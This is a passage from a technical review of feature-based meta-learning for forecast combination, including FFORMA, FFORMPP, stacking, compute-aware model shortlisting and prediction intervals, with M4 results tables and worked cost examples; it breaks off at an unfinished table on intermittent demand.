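FFORMA's OWA was 2% above the winner's, almost 7% below theta's and 19% below the simple average's, although Ankile and Krange's text gives a gap of 14% for the average of FFORMA's own nine models, which would mean that average had an OWA of about 0.97. The simple average did badly on either figure. The pool contains methods that fail on whole groups of series, such as the random walk on hourly data, and equal weights leave their errors in the combined forecast.

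The organisers' simple combination, an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, is a harder test. It scored 0.899 on the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, about the same as ARIMA or theta alone. The median of four simple models, which came sixth, is harder still. Ankile and Krange note that second and sixth place were only 0.010 apart in OWA. Learned weights on nine models, with 42 features and a training table of 100,000 series, therefore beat an untrained median of four by about 1%.

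### What it costs to run all nine

FFORMA has to fit every model to every series before it can combine their forecasts. SAS's figure for the second-placed entry is about 28 seconds a series. At that rate, one machine would need almost ten days to forecast 30,000 products, which is too long for a firm that wants new forecasts every Monday. Sixteen machines would finish in under 15 hours, since each series can be processed separately.

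Building the training table took another 900,000 model fits, nine for each of the 100,000 shortened series. The trees train quickly by comparison. Computing the weights adds little time to the online phase, because calculating the features takes far less time than the exhaustive ARIMA search.

The firm can reduce compute by shrinking the pool. *FRANS* (2022), a paper on learning features automatically, reports that removing any one model in the original FFORMA tests reduced accuracy by less than 1%. If that holds on the firm's data, the slow models are the first to try removing. The forecaster can test this simply by deleting a model's column from the table of errors and retraining the trees.

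The models in the pool also have to suit the data. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) keeps FFORMA's trees and features but swaps in models that suit weekly series. With its original pool, FFORMA had already ranked second by MASE on M4's weekly data.

The R code is useful for such trials because it prints the OWA of the weighted forecast, the plain average, the single model with the highest weight, the best model overall and the oracle for any set of series with known outcomes. It leaves out the median, which a firm should add.

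### Averaging, selecting and stacking

The same trained trees can be used for both combination and selection, since the model with the highest weight can be selected. Cawood and van Zyl used this to compare averaging with selection on their pool of five models. They also tried two neural alternatives. One is a network trained to predict which model is best, with its output probabilities used as weights. The other is stacking, where a network takes the five forecasts for one future step, along with some features, and outputs its own forecast. Stacking trains on the actual values, so it can learn from cases where the models' errors cancel, and its output doesn't have to lie between the lowest and highest forecasts.

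van Zyl (2023), in *Late Meta-learning Fusion Using Representation Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, added a method called DeFORMA to the same comparison. DeFORMA drops the 42 features. A neural network built for images, adapted to one dimension, reads the series and outputs the weights, with the same loss as FFORMA. In front of it stand two layers of filters. The weights of each filter in the first layer sum to zero, so it computes differences between nearby values. In the second they sum to one, so each filter computes a moving average.

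The table gives average OWA for each M4 frequency, where lower is better:

| Method | Hourly | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN alone | 0.440 | 1.046 | 0.864 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.778 |
| Plain average of five | 0.847 | 0.985 | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.804 |
| Highest-weighted model only | 0.427 | 0.984 | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.826 | 0.745 |
| FFORMA | 0.415 | 0.983 | 0.725 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.732 |
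| Network trained on labels | 0.428 | 0.979 | 0.718 | 0.813 | 0.828 | 0.746 |
| Stacking | 1.427 | 0.927 | 0.810 | 0.833 | 0.838 | 0.771 |
| DeFORMA | 0.423 | 0.972 | 0.700 | 0.802 | 0.810 | 0.729 |

These scores are not comparable with the 0.838 that FFORMA scored in the M4 competition, because the pool includes the M4 winner and the meta-learners were trained on test-period errors. Comparisons between the meta-learners are fair, since all of them had that advantage.

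Averaging beat selection at every frequency, but only slightly. Over the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, FFORMA scored 0.788 and its highest-weighted model alone scored 0.798, a difference of 1.3%. To get that gain, the firm has to run five models instead of one. *FRANS* cites a much larger gain over model selection, 10%, from the original FFORMA paper. The choice of pool may explain part of the gap between the two results. ES-RNN was clearly the strongest model in Cawood and van Zyl's pool at most frequencies, which makes picking one model safer than it is among nine statistical methods of similar quality.

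The network trained on labels scored 0.801, and the random forest that trained on labels and picked one model scored 0.805. Averaging helped less in this comparison than it did for the trees trained on errors.

Daily data are the exception. The five models' scores lie between 0.98 and 1.05, too close for any weighting to help much, and FFORMA's 0.983 is almost the same as the plain average's score. On the median series, the plain average was clearly better than FFORMA, at 0.656 against 0.723. Stacking did best on both measures, with a mean of 0.927 and a median of 0.646. Cawood and van Zyl conclude that stacking suits pools whose models perform alike, where the only remaining gain comes from errors that cancel out.

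Another possible explanation is data leakage. M4's daily series contain many near-copies, and cross-validation that splits the series at random can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. A stacking network learns from the actual values, so it could reproduce a fortnight it had already seen in a copy. FFORMA learns only which model did well, so it would gain less from the same leak. Repeating the test without the copies would show how far leakage explains the 0.927.

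Stacking did much worse than the plain average on hourly data, scoring 1.427 against 0.847. Cawood and van Zyl attribute this partly to the small dataset (414 series) and the long horizon (48 steps). The network also treats each future step separately and ignores temporal order.

DeFORMA was better than FFORMA at four frequencies and slightly worse on hourly and monthly data. Its largest gain was 3%, on the 359 weekly series. Across the three large groups, which contain most of the series, the average weighted by number of series was 0.786 for DeFORMA and 0.788 for FFORMA, so learning the features barely changed the result. Accuracy dropped markedly when van Zyl removed either of the two filter layers. DeFORMA saves the firm from computing 42 features for each product, but it still needs every model's forecast, so the total compute is about the same. *FRANS* replaces FFORMA's features with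 16 learned ones but keeps the trees. Its main practical advantage is that it can handle series too short for some of the usual features.

N-BEATS, a neural network that forecasts directly, makes these gains look smaller. It scored 0.800 on quarterly data, better than every ensemble in the table, and 0.799 over the three large groups, against FFORMA's 0.788. N-BEATS had no access to test-period errors, so this comparison probably understates how well a single strong model competes.

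### Training on the combined forecast

Some methods score the combination itself, which removes the tendency to favour one model. *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features* (2021) computes the weights with a softmax, like FFORMA, but from a linear function of the features instead of trees, so a forecaster can see how each feature affects each weight. A screening step first reduces a large set of features to a short list of candidates. The method combines probability forecasts and trains on the log predictive score, the logarithm of the probability density that the combination gave to the value that occurred.

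Suppose one model gave the outcome a density of 0.4 in January and 0.1 in February, and the other model did the reverse. Either model alone has a total log score of log 0.4 + log 0.1 = −3.22. Equal weights give a density of 0.25 in both months and a better total of −2.77. Under a loss that is linear in the weights, like FFORMA's, the two models would tie, so every set of weights would score the same. Kang and colleagues used diversity as features but kept FFORMA's weighted-error loss, so their training doesn't reward combining models whose errors cancel.

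Ankile and Krange's method, DONUT, changes most of FFORMA. It adds five models to the original nine, including a straight line fitted to the history, a model that returns to its long-run mean, and two regressions that predict the extreme top and bottom of the range. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild each series, supplies 32 more features. A neural network outputs the weights and is trained to minimize OWA against the actual values.

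DONUT's OWA on M4 was 0.830 against FFORMA's 0.838, a statistically significant improvement of 1% (*p* = 0.006). DONUT changed the pool, the features, the meta-learner and the training target together, so it is hard to say which change helped. When Ankile and Krange scrambled one feature at a time, the two that mattered most came from the autoencoder, but scrambling even the most important feature raised OWA by only 0.004. DONUT spread its weight across six to ten models for most series and ten or more for 27%, so a firm could not skip many of the 14.

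They also calculated the best scores FFORMA's pool could have achieved with hindsight. Choosing the best single model for each series gives an average MASE of 1.053, and choosing the best weights gives 0.944, while FFORMA scored 1.551. A single model was the best possible combination in only 34% of cases, and no series needed more than seven models.

These limits are even less attainable than the selection oracle's, because nine weights chosen after the fact can fit much of the noise in the six test values of a yearly series. Perfect weights beat perfect selection by 10%, while in Cawood and van Zyl's test learned weights beat learned selection by 1.3%, though with a different pool. A meta-learner that sees only the history of a series seems unable to achieve most of the theoretical advantage of weighting.

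Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) found that non-negative weights summing to one act like shrunken estimates. This gives a theoretical reason for using the softmax, which imposes those limits, and helps to explain why FFORMA's weights can improve on an average where unrestricted weights often fail. FFORMA has to infer good weights from errors, while the network in *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains on simulated mixtures whose correct weights are known. That approach works only to the extent that real series behave like the simulated mixtures. It also saves no computing on Monday, because the firm still has to run both models.

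## Ranking the models and running only a few

FFORMA can't weight a model without that model's forecast, so its learned weights save no fitting time. FFORMPP (Feature-based FORecast Model Performance Prediction) learns from the same kind of training table but predicts every model's error before any model runs. Talagala and colleagues run the four models with the lowest predicted error and use the median of their forecasts.

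For one monthly product, the firm computes the features, predicts the MASE of each of the ten models, fits the four with the lowest predictions, and takes the median of their forecasts for each future month. The median of four numbers is the mean of the middle two, so if the forecasts are 94, 101, 103 and 140, the combined forecast is 102 and the outlying 140 has little effect. With only two models, the median is the mean, so one bad forecast gets half the weight. All four models have to run, although only two determine the forecast in any given month.

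### Predicting ten errors at once

FFORMPP uses 37 features, by the count of Li and colleagues. Its regression comes from Li and Villani (2011), in *Efficient Bayesian Multivariate Surface Regression*, who designed it for several outcomes that depend on the same inputs:

$$Y = X_oB_o + X_a(\xi_a)B_a + X_s(\xi_s)B_s + E$$

Each row of *Y* is a reference series, and each column holds one forecasting model's errors. The three terms are a linear part, an additive part and an interaction part, and *E* is the residual. The *B* matrices hold the coefficients.

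In the linear part, each feature raises or lowers a model's predicted error at a constant rate. The additive part lets that rate change with the feature's value, so trend strength might hardly matter below 0.5 and matter a lot above it. The interaction part handles features whose effect depends on other features. Suppose a random walk with drift has a MASE of 1.0 on series with neither trend nor season, 0.7 on series with only a trend, and 1.6 on series with only a season. Adding the two effects predicts 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.3 for series with both. If the true figure is 1.5, no sum of separate curves can fit all four values, and the interaction part has to add the missing 0.2.

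The curves bend at points called knots, marked ξ in the equation. In Li and Villani's example, thin-plate splines, a knot contributes $r^2\log r$, where *r* is its distance from the series' features. The contribution is 0 at the knot, −0.18 at a distance of 0.6, 0 again at 1 and 9.9 at 3. This rapid growth at larger distances is one way a flexible regression can go badly wrong on a series far from its training data.

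Placing the knots is difficult because no grid could cover the feature space. Splitting each of 37 features into just a high and a low half gives 2³⁷ cells, or about 137 billion, and the monthly reference set has 12,045 series. Li and Villani instead estimate the knot positions. Their algorithm repeatedly proposes new positions for all the knots together, using the slope of the probability function to choose good directions, and keeps the positions that explain the data well. The additive part captures most of the bending, so the interaction part needs few knots.

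A model this flexible could fit noise, so the method shrinks the coefficients towards zero. It estimates how much to shrink each of the three parts separately for each outcome. If interactions help to predict ARIMA's error but not theta's, the regression can keep them for ARIMA and nearly remove them for theta.

Li and Villani's model gains from predicting all the errors together in two ways. All the outcomes share one set of knots, so ten columns of errors help to locate each bend. The model also estimates how the unexplained parts of the errors move together, which matters because a hard series tends to be hard for every model. Ten ordinary linear regressions with the same inputs would get exactly the same coefficients whether they were estimated jointly or one by one.

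Suppose the regression predicts a MASE of 1.00 for one model and 1.05 for another, each with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the prediction errors were independent, the first model would have a 55% chance of being better. If they had a correlation of 0.95, the chance would be 70%, because most of the uncertainty would be about the series and affect both models alike. FFORMPP doesn't use these probabilities because it ranks models by predicted error alone. The correlations also can't be used to tell whether two forecasts miss in opposite directions, since MASE measures only the size of a miss.

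In the M4 results with simulated training data, the surface regression scored 1.48 on yearly, quarterly and monthly series, and separate linear regressions scored 1.65. That 10% gap supports combining joint prediction with nonlinear fitting, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### Accuracy by number of models run

The table shows averages of the M4 scores that Talagala and colleagues published for the 95,000 yearly, quarterly and monthly series, again weighted by the number of series at each frequency.

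| Method | Models run per series | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA for every series | 1 | 1.59 |
| FFORMS | 1 | 1.57 |
| FFORMPP, top-ranked model | 1 | 1.64 |
| FFORMPP, top two | 2 | 1.56 |
| FFORMPP, top four | 4 | 1.48 |
| FFORMPP, top six | 6 | 1.50 |
| FFORMA | 9 | 1.47 |
| Median of the whole pool | 7 or 10 | 1.58 |
| Mean of the whole pool | 7 or 10 | 1.98 |

Running only the top-ranked model was 3% worse than using ARIMA for everything. Adding the second-ranked model lowered the error by 5%, and running four lowered it by 10%. FFORMPP is therefore poor at picking a single model but good at shortlisting several. Shortlisting is easier because it only requires ranking several good models near the top, in any order, rather than putting the best one first.

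The top four also beat the median of the whole pool by 6%. The median already ignores extreme forecasts, but it tends to be mediocre when half the pool is mediocre, so removing the weak models improves it.

FFORMA did better still, by less than 1%, but it used nine models and had the advantage of training on earlier parts of the M4 series themselves. A firm that can train on its own catalogue might find the gap smaller or reversed.

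On yearly data the top four scored 3.07, and so did the random walk with drift on its own, which takes almost no time to run. A firm could use it instead of the top four for every yearly series and still score 1.48 overall. The top four did better than the best single model on quarterly series (1.13 against 1.16) and monthly series (0.89 against 0.93). Overall, they were 2% better than one well-chosen default for each frequency, which would have scored 1.51.

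Some of that 2% may be luck, because Talagala and colleagues compared different numbers of models on the M4 test data and then recommended the number that did best there. The scores for four and six models are only 0.02 apart, so a new dataset could easily reverse their order. The paper also lists seven candidate models for yearly series but gives a score for the top eight. Either the list or the label is wrong, so the yearly scores for large subsets deserve less trust.

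M4 also tests each series from a single forecast origin. Chance errors mostly average out over 95,000 series, but the results don't show how often a product's four models would change from one Monday to the next. Replacing one of the four models should change the forecast less than switching from one model to another when only one is used.

The firm can choose how many models to run without relying on M4. It needs a reference table that stores the forecasts as well as the errors, because the error of a median forecast can't be calculated from the errors of the individual forecasts. It can then try two to five models without fitting any again.

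### Does running four models cost less than running ten?

Running four models instead of ten probably saves much less than 60% of the compute, because the slowest model is usually among the four. FFORMPP put automatic ARIMA in its top four for 89% of monthly series, and ARIMA takes 448 of the 666 seconds needed to run the whole pool on 100 series. Running ARIMA on only 89% of the series would take about 0.89 × 448 = 399 seconds. Adding the other models in proportion to how often FFORMPP chose them brings the total to about 536 seconds, a saving of 20%.

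Talagala and colleagues report 190 seconds. The estimate of 536 seconds assumes that a model takes the same time on every series. ARIMA might be quicker on the series where FFORMPP chose it, but that can't explain much of the gap. To fit within 190 seconds, the 89 ARIMA runs would have had to take about 2 seconds each, and ARIMA would have had to take more than 23 seconds on each of the 11 series where FFORMPP didn't choose it. Running several processors in parallel could have shortened the wait without reducing the compute. The 190 seconds probably cover little more than computing the features and predicting the errors. In that case the total time is up to 726 seconds, more than running all ten models without a meta-learner.

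Ranking by accuracy tends to keep the slowest models because their extra computation often improves their forecasts. Automatic ARIMA's long search makes it the most accurate single model on M4's monthly data, so a ranking based only on accuracy will keep choosing it. Running the other nine models on every series would take 218 seconds, less than half the estimated time for the four that FFORMPP chooses.

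A Pareto comparison puts accuracy and time side by side. As *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026), a paper on pretrained forecasting models, defines it, one model dominates another if it is at least as good on both error and cost and strictly better on one of them. The models that nothing dominates form the Pareto frontier. For M4's monthly series:

| Method | MASE | Seconds for 100 series |
|---|---|---|
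| Random walk with drift | 1.18 | under 2 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.95 | 116 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.93 | 448 |
| FFORMPP, top four | 0.89 | 190 reported, 536 estimated without features |
| Median of all ten | 0.95 | 666 |

Exponential smoothing has the same MASE as the median of all ten models and takes about a sixth of the time. If the top four really take 190 seconds per hundred products, they are faster and more accurate than ARIMA, and a firm would have no reason to run ARIMA alone. If they take 536 seconds or more, both options are on the frontier, and the top four take at least 20% longer than ARIMA for a 4% lower error. For 30,000 monthly products, 536 seconds per hundred comes to about 45 hours on one machine, compared with 56 hours for all ten models.

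FFORMA looks far slower than FFORMPP. It takes about 28 seconds per series by SAS's figures, while FFORMPP takes 5.4 seconds with four models and 6.7 with its whole pool. The comparison is rough because the machines and the mix of series differ, but the number of models can't explain most of the gap. FFORMA ran ARIMA without the usual shortcuts, and changing that setting would probably save a firm more time than cutting its pool from ten models to four.

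### Putting a price on time

A firm can make the ranking account for compute by adding a charge for each second a model takes. If $\hat{E}_k$ is model *k*'s predicted MASE and $c_k$ its run time, the firm ranks the models by

$$\hat{E}_k+\lambda c_k$$

The constant λ is the amount of extra MASE the firm will accept to save one second on one series. With λ = 0, the ranking is the same as FFORMPP's. The example below uses the measured speeds for monthly series, invented predictions for one product, and λ = 0.03. The times for the last two models round to zero.

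| Model | Predicted MASE | Seconds | Score with λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.84 | 4.48 | 0.974 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.895 |
| Theta | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.889 |
| Random walk with drift | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.950 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.02 | 0.00 | 1.020 |

Without the penalty for computing time, the top three models are ARIMA, exponential smoothing and theta, which together take 5.93 seconds and have an average predicted MASE of 0.86. With the penalty, the random walk with drift replaces ARIMA, which cuts the time by 76% to 1.45 seconds and raises the average predicted MASE to 0.90. ARIMA's penalty is 0.13, so it stays in the top three only for products where the regression predicts that it will beat the model it would displace by at least that much. If its predicted MASE were 0.70 instead of 0.84, its score including the penalty would be 0.834 and it would rank first.

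The compute budget determines λ. Running exponential smoothing, theta and the random walk with drift on all 30,000 products takes about 12 hours on one machine, and adding ARIMA takes another 3.7 hours for every tenth of the catalogue. With 20 hours, the firm can run ARIMA on about a fifth of its products, so it should adjust λ until the ranking selects ARIMA for that share. It can do this on the reference table, where the errors and run times are already known.

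The compute penalty is calculated as if each model would forecast alone, which is a flaw when the firm combines models. ARIMA is more useful as the only model than as a fourth added to a median of three decent forecasts. A more careful version adds models one at a time, each time picking the one that most reduces the combined error per second of compute, measured on similar reference series. It stops when that reduction per second falls below λ. This requires stored forecasts and more arithmetic, but no extra model fits.

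### Letting the data choose how many

Lemke and Gabrys (2010), in *Meta-learning for time series forecasting and forecast combination*, had already found that combining models by their predicted rank beat picking one model. Some of their features described the pool of forecasts rather than the series. For example, they grouped the forecasts by past performance, then counted how many fell in the best group and measured how far that group was from the next best. These features tended to improve the combinations, but computing them requires running every model first, so they don't save compute.

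Combining the same number of models for every series is a compromise, because the best number varies. One model may clearly beat the rest on a stable seasonal product, while ten may be equally good on a noisy product, where averaging more of them would help. Vaiciukynas, Danenas and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Step Meta-Learning for Time-Series Forecasting Ensemble*, trained one random forest to rank 22 models and another to predict how many to combine.

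Each series had 390 features, 130 each from the series itself, its changes from one period to the next and its logarithm. The ranking forest was trained on each model's average rank over six error measures, so that no single measure decided the order. Ties went to the faster model. The forest's training objective penalised mistakes near the top of the ranking more than those lower down, which suits a method that never runs the lower models. The second forest learned from trials that added the top-ranked models to the combination one at a time and recorded which number gave the lowest error.

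The tests used 12,561 microeconomic series from M4, at horizons from 15 days to ten years. Vaiciukynas and colleagues trained on half the series, tested on the other half and then swapped the halves. Their method's average sMAPE was 9.21%, against 11.05% for theta and 11.41% for the M4 organisers' average of three exponential smoothing methods. Its MASE was 1.15, against 1.33 for theta. On monthly series, sMAPE fell from 12.15% to 9.10% at six months ahead and from 9.54% to 8.49% at two years ahead.

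The 9.21% came from weighting each model by the reciprocal of its rank. With four models, the weights are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. Equal weights scored 9.25%, so the weighting hardly mattered once the ranking had chosen the models. FFORMPP similarly does well with a plain median.

These results are good evidence for ranking the models but weak evidence for learning how many to use. Vaiciukynas and colleagues compared their method with two light benchmarks, but not with a fixed number of models, such as four, or with the median forecast of all 22. The forest that chose the number also fitted its training data worse than the one that ranked the models. Always using the top four might have scored nearly as well.

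Similar models tend to have similar errors, so they rank close together. Four of the pool's 22 models are versions of ARIMA, and three more use the same automatic exponential smoothing, either directly, after removing the seasonal pattern or at several levels of aggregation. The top four could all be versions of ARIMA, which would take a lot of compute and produce forecasts too similar for the median to help much. The firm could prevent this by allowing each family only one or two places on the list.

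The offline phase required about two million model fits, because Vaiciukynas and colleagues cut each series at several points to get 92,846 training cases and fitted 22 models to each. For each new product, the firm has to compute 390 features, though it could drop the least useful ones. The most important features were measures of entropy and long memory, and a standard set that includes autocorrelation, stability and lumpiness.

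### Trimming a pool after running it

Forecast trimming also shortens the list of models, but it uses their errors on the series itself instead of features. Wang, Kang and Li (2022), in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, tested the algorithm described earlier, which removes models one at a time and weighs accuracy against diversity. It evaluates the models on one held-out horizon and stops when a removal would lower the score by less than 5%.

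On M4, with nine models much like FFORMA's, trimming lowered the MASE of a plain average by 8%, from 1.656 to 1.518. Of three simpler versions, trimming on accuracy alone also scored 1.518, and removing only the models with erratic errors scored 1.623. Keeping the models that disagreed most, whatever their accuracy, scored 2.266, much worse than not trimming. On M3, the full algorithm scored 1.389 and the untrimmed average 1.382, so trimming doesn't always help.

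These scores can't be compared with FFORMPP's 1.48 or the M4 leaderboard because Wang and colleagues divide the error on daily series by the average change over seven days, while the competition used the average change over one day. The seven-day change is usually larger, which makes the daily MASE lower.

Accuracy alone did as well as accuracy plus diversity, which is encouraging for FFORMPP because it also ignores diversity. To tell when diversity matters, Wang and colleagues suggest dividing the spread of the forecasts by their average squared error on the held-out data. If the ratio is below 0.2, trimming on accuracy is enough, and if it is above 0.5, the full algorithm is better. When actual sales are 100, forecasts of 90 and 106 have a ratio of 64/68 = 0.94, and forecasts of 106 and 110 have a ratio of 4/68 = 0.06. In the first case the errors partly cancel, so the pair is worth keeping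 even if one model is weak. In the second the two models make nearly the same mistake, so the firm may as well keep only the better one.

Trimming saves no compute the first time, because every model has to forecast the held-out period, but it can save compute later if the firm reuses the result. Trimming nine models to four once a quarter and running those four on each of 13 Mondays takes 9 + 13 × 4 = 61 fits per product, compared with 117 for running all nine every week. FFORMPP ranks models for a new product without held-out forecasts, so it also works for a product with a year of sales, where holding out the last few months would leave almost no data for fitting the models.

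Wang and colleagues review studies of human forecasters that point to a similar number. Combining the best five or so forecasters has worked well in many settings, and adding more has brought smaller and smaller gains.

### Shortlisting for a whole dataset

Borchert, Salinas and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, treat compute as a goal alongside accuracy. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 44 public datasets, trying several settings for most of the neural networks. They recorded each one's error and its latency, the average time to forecast one series. Their error measure covers the whole range of outcomes a model predicts, not just a single number.

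ParetoSelect trains a small neural network to rank 247 model configurations on both error and latency, then picks a shortlist of models spread along the predicted Pareto frontier, from fast to accurate. A shortlist's score is the area it dominates on a chart of error against latency, with both axes rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the true frontier has models at (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.1), which together dominate an area of 0.63. A shortlist without the middle model dominates 0.48, so its shortfall is 0.15. Over the 44 datasets, with each one held out in turn, ParetoSelect's shortlist of ten models had an average shortfall of about 0.06, and the best alternative about 0.20. Choosing at random took 27 models to do as well.

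They also built combinations under a time limit, adding the model with the lowest predicted error as long as the total latency stayed under the limit. The table gives each method's latency as a multiple of the seasonal naive method's, and the average rank of its error across the datasets (lower is better).

| Method | Relative latency | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 31,100 | 13.9 |
| Theta | 25 | 15.6 |
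| Temporal Fusion Transformer, the best single model | 5 | 8.7 |
| Combination capped at 10 ms | 24 | 8.3 |
| Combination capped at 100 ms | 158 | 5.6 |
| Combination of ten, no cap | 196 | 4.4 |

ARIMA took more than a thousand times as long as theta and ranked less than two places higher. The capped combination ranked seven places higher than theta at the same latency. At 100 milliseconds a series, forecasting 30,000 products would take 50 minutes, compared with about 45 hours for the four models selected by FFORMPP.

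The latency figures exclude training, which takes most of the compute for neural networks and has to happen before the first forecast. Borchert and colleagues also choose models for a whole dataset at a time, so every product in a retailer's catalogue gets the same ones. Their ranking network takes only a model's settings as input, not the data, so a retailer and a power company would get much the same shortlist. The predicted latencies are also averages. With default settings, the Temporal Fusion Transformer exceeded a 2.5-millisecond limit on 17 of the 44 datasets, so a firm with a hard deadline should time the shortlisted models on its own series before relying on them.

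## Training for intervals, intermittent demand and business cost

A meta-learner is trained to choose the models with the lowest training loss, so the choice of loss determines which model counts as best. For example, a spare part might sell nothing on seven days out of ten and five units on each of the other three, in no particular pattern. The table gives the scores of three constant daily forecasts for this part. The stock cost assumes that the firm puts the forecast number of units on the shelf each morning and pays 1 for every unsold unit and 9 for every lost sale.

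| Daily forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Stock cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.25 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |

The loss can change whether the firm should use one model or combine several. If the pool has only two models, one that forecasts 0 and one that forecasts 5, the firm minimises squared error by combining them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a forecast of 1.5. It minimises absolute error by using the first model alone, and stock cost by using the second alone.

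### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability, usually 95%. Its coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside it. Coverage alone is a poor target, because a forecaster could give absurdly wide intervals to 95% of series and absurdly narrow ones to the rest, and have almost perfect coverage. The M4 competition therefore ranked intervals by the mean scaled interval score (MSIS), which also penalises width. With *L* and *U* as the lower and upper limits, and *Q* as the same denominator as in MASE,

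$$\text{MSIS}=\frac{1}{QH}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[(U_h-L_h)+\tfrac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,L_h-y_{T+h})+\tfrac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,y_{T+h}-U_h)\Big]$$

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit by which the actual value falls outside the interval adds a penalty of 40 before dividing by *Q*. If *Q* is 10 and actual sales are 100, an interval from 80 to 120 scores 40/10 = 4. An interval from 90 to 98 is narrower but misses by 2, so it scores (8 + 80)/10 = 8.8. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 to the width and cuts the penalty by 40 whenever the actual value lies above it. This lowers the average score as long as sales exceed the limit more than one time in 40, or 2.5% of the time. The same holds for the lower limit, so the best interval leaves out 2.5% on each side.

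FFORMA's M4 entry centred each interval on its own combined point forecast. Montero-Manso set the half-width to a weighted sum of the half-widths of the 95% intervals from theta, the naive method and the seasonal naive method. He fitted the weights by minimising MSIS on the training table, with a separate set for each step of the horizon and the same sets for every series. If the half-widths are 20, 30 and 25 and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the new half-width is 26, and a forecast of 210 gets an interval from 184 to 236. The weights don't have to sum to one, so the fit can widen all the intervals if the models' own are too narrow. The three models were already in the pool, so the intervals needed no extra model fits.

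Wang, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*, used features to set the interval weights for each series. They describe FFORMA's intervals as an equal-weights average, but FFORMA's competition documentation describes the fitted weights above. They used a pool of eight models and a reference set of 80,000 GRATIS series. For each model, a regression that sums one smooth curve per feature predicts the logarithm of that model's MSIS.

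The method converts the predictions for one series into weights by subtracting each one from the pool's average, dividing by the standard deviation across models, and applying a softmax. It then drops every model whose weight is below a threshold, set as a fixed fraction of the largest weight. A threshold of 0 keeps the whole pool and 1 keeps only the top model. On the reference set, the error fell and then rose as the threshold increased, and 0.2 was best for weighted averages.

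Suppose three models have predicted scores of 8, 10 and 20, which give them weights of 0.56, 0.35 and 0.08. The third weight is only 15% of the first, so the firm drops that model and rescales the other two weights to 0.61 and 0.39. The combined interval averages the remaining models' lower limits and, separately, their upper limits. The midpoint of this interval is the point forecast.

Because the scores are divided by their standard deviation, predicted scores of 8.00, 8.18 and 8.77 give the same weights. The firm would therefore drop the third model here too, although it is predicted to be only 10% worse than the best.

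The table gives MSIS on M4 for 95% intervals (lower is better). The last column is the gap between actual coverage and 95%, in percentage points.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All three | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 winner | 23.9 | 8.55 | 7.21 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| FFORMA | 27.5 | 9.38 | 8.66 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Exponential smoothing | 34.9 | 9.45 | 8.30 | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| Equal weights, whole pool | 38.1 | 9.48 | 9.01 | 16.2 | – |
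| Feature weights, whole pool | 32.2 | 9.08 | 8.05 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Feature weights, chosen models | 32.9 | 9.23 | 7.86 | 14.3 | 4.8 |

Feature-based weights beat exponential smoothing by 5% and equal weights by 12%. Dropping the weaker models made the average score slightly worse overall but better on monthly data. Feature-based weights were 9% better than FFORMA on monthly series and 20% worse on yearly ones. Their yearly intervals missed 95% coverage by 12.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for FFORMA. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so theirs must have been about 82%. When nearly all the intervals being averaged are too narrow, weights that sum to one can't make the average wide enough. A firm could probably gain by using features to choose the models and one fitted multiplier per horizon to correct the interval width.

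The midpoints were also good point forecasts, with a MASE of 1.48, the same as FFORMPP's top four. As with FFORMPP, running only the chosen models saves little compute, because the method most often chose the slow ones (ARIMA, exponential smoothing and TBATS).

### Series with many zeros

Demand is intermittent when many periods have no sales. Spare parts are the usual example, and about 60% of the daily product sales in the Walmart data are zeros. When actual sales are zero, any positive forecast has an sMAPE of 200%, whether it is 0.1 or 100. MASE uses absolute errors, so always forecasting zero often scores best on a product that sells on fewer than half of all days.

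In *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2022) therefore trained on RMSSE, a squared-error measure. It divides the mean squared forecast error by the mean squared change from one period to the next in the training data, then takes the square root. They kept FFORMA's trees and weighted-error loss but replaced the pool and the features.

Half of their 12 models are designed for intermittent demand. Croston's method, the oldest, separately smooths the size of each sale and the gap between sales. If a part sells 4 units at a time, every third month on average, the method forecasts 4/3 units a month. It updates only when a sale occurs, so its forecast for a discontinued part never falls. A later method, TSB, updates the probability of a sale every period, so its forecast shrinks with each month of zeros. Others add up sales over longer periods to remove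 many of the zeros, forecast the totals, and divide the results back into single periods.

Li and colleagues argue that features designed for fast-moving series don't suit irregular data full of zeros. They use nine:

- the average gap between sales and the share of periods with no sales
- how much the size of sales varies, the average change between periods, the share of values far from the mean, and whether the variance is rising or falling
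- approximate entropy, a measure of irregularity
- the recent part's share of the series' sum of squares, and the share of the series taken up by zeros at its end

In the series 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, zeros make up 80% of the values, and the closing run of zeros makes up 40%. The length of the closing run, as a share of the series, was the most important feature on both datasets, which makes sense because a long run may mean that the product is obsolete. Adding features in order of importance raised the error, so the top three did better than all nine.

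A second version replaces the features with the 66 pairwise disagreements between the 12 models' forecasts. The table shows RMSSE on 5,000 monthly series from the Royal Air Force and the 30,490 Walmart series.

| Method | Air Force, 3 months | Air Force, 12 months | Walmart, 28 days |
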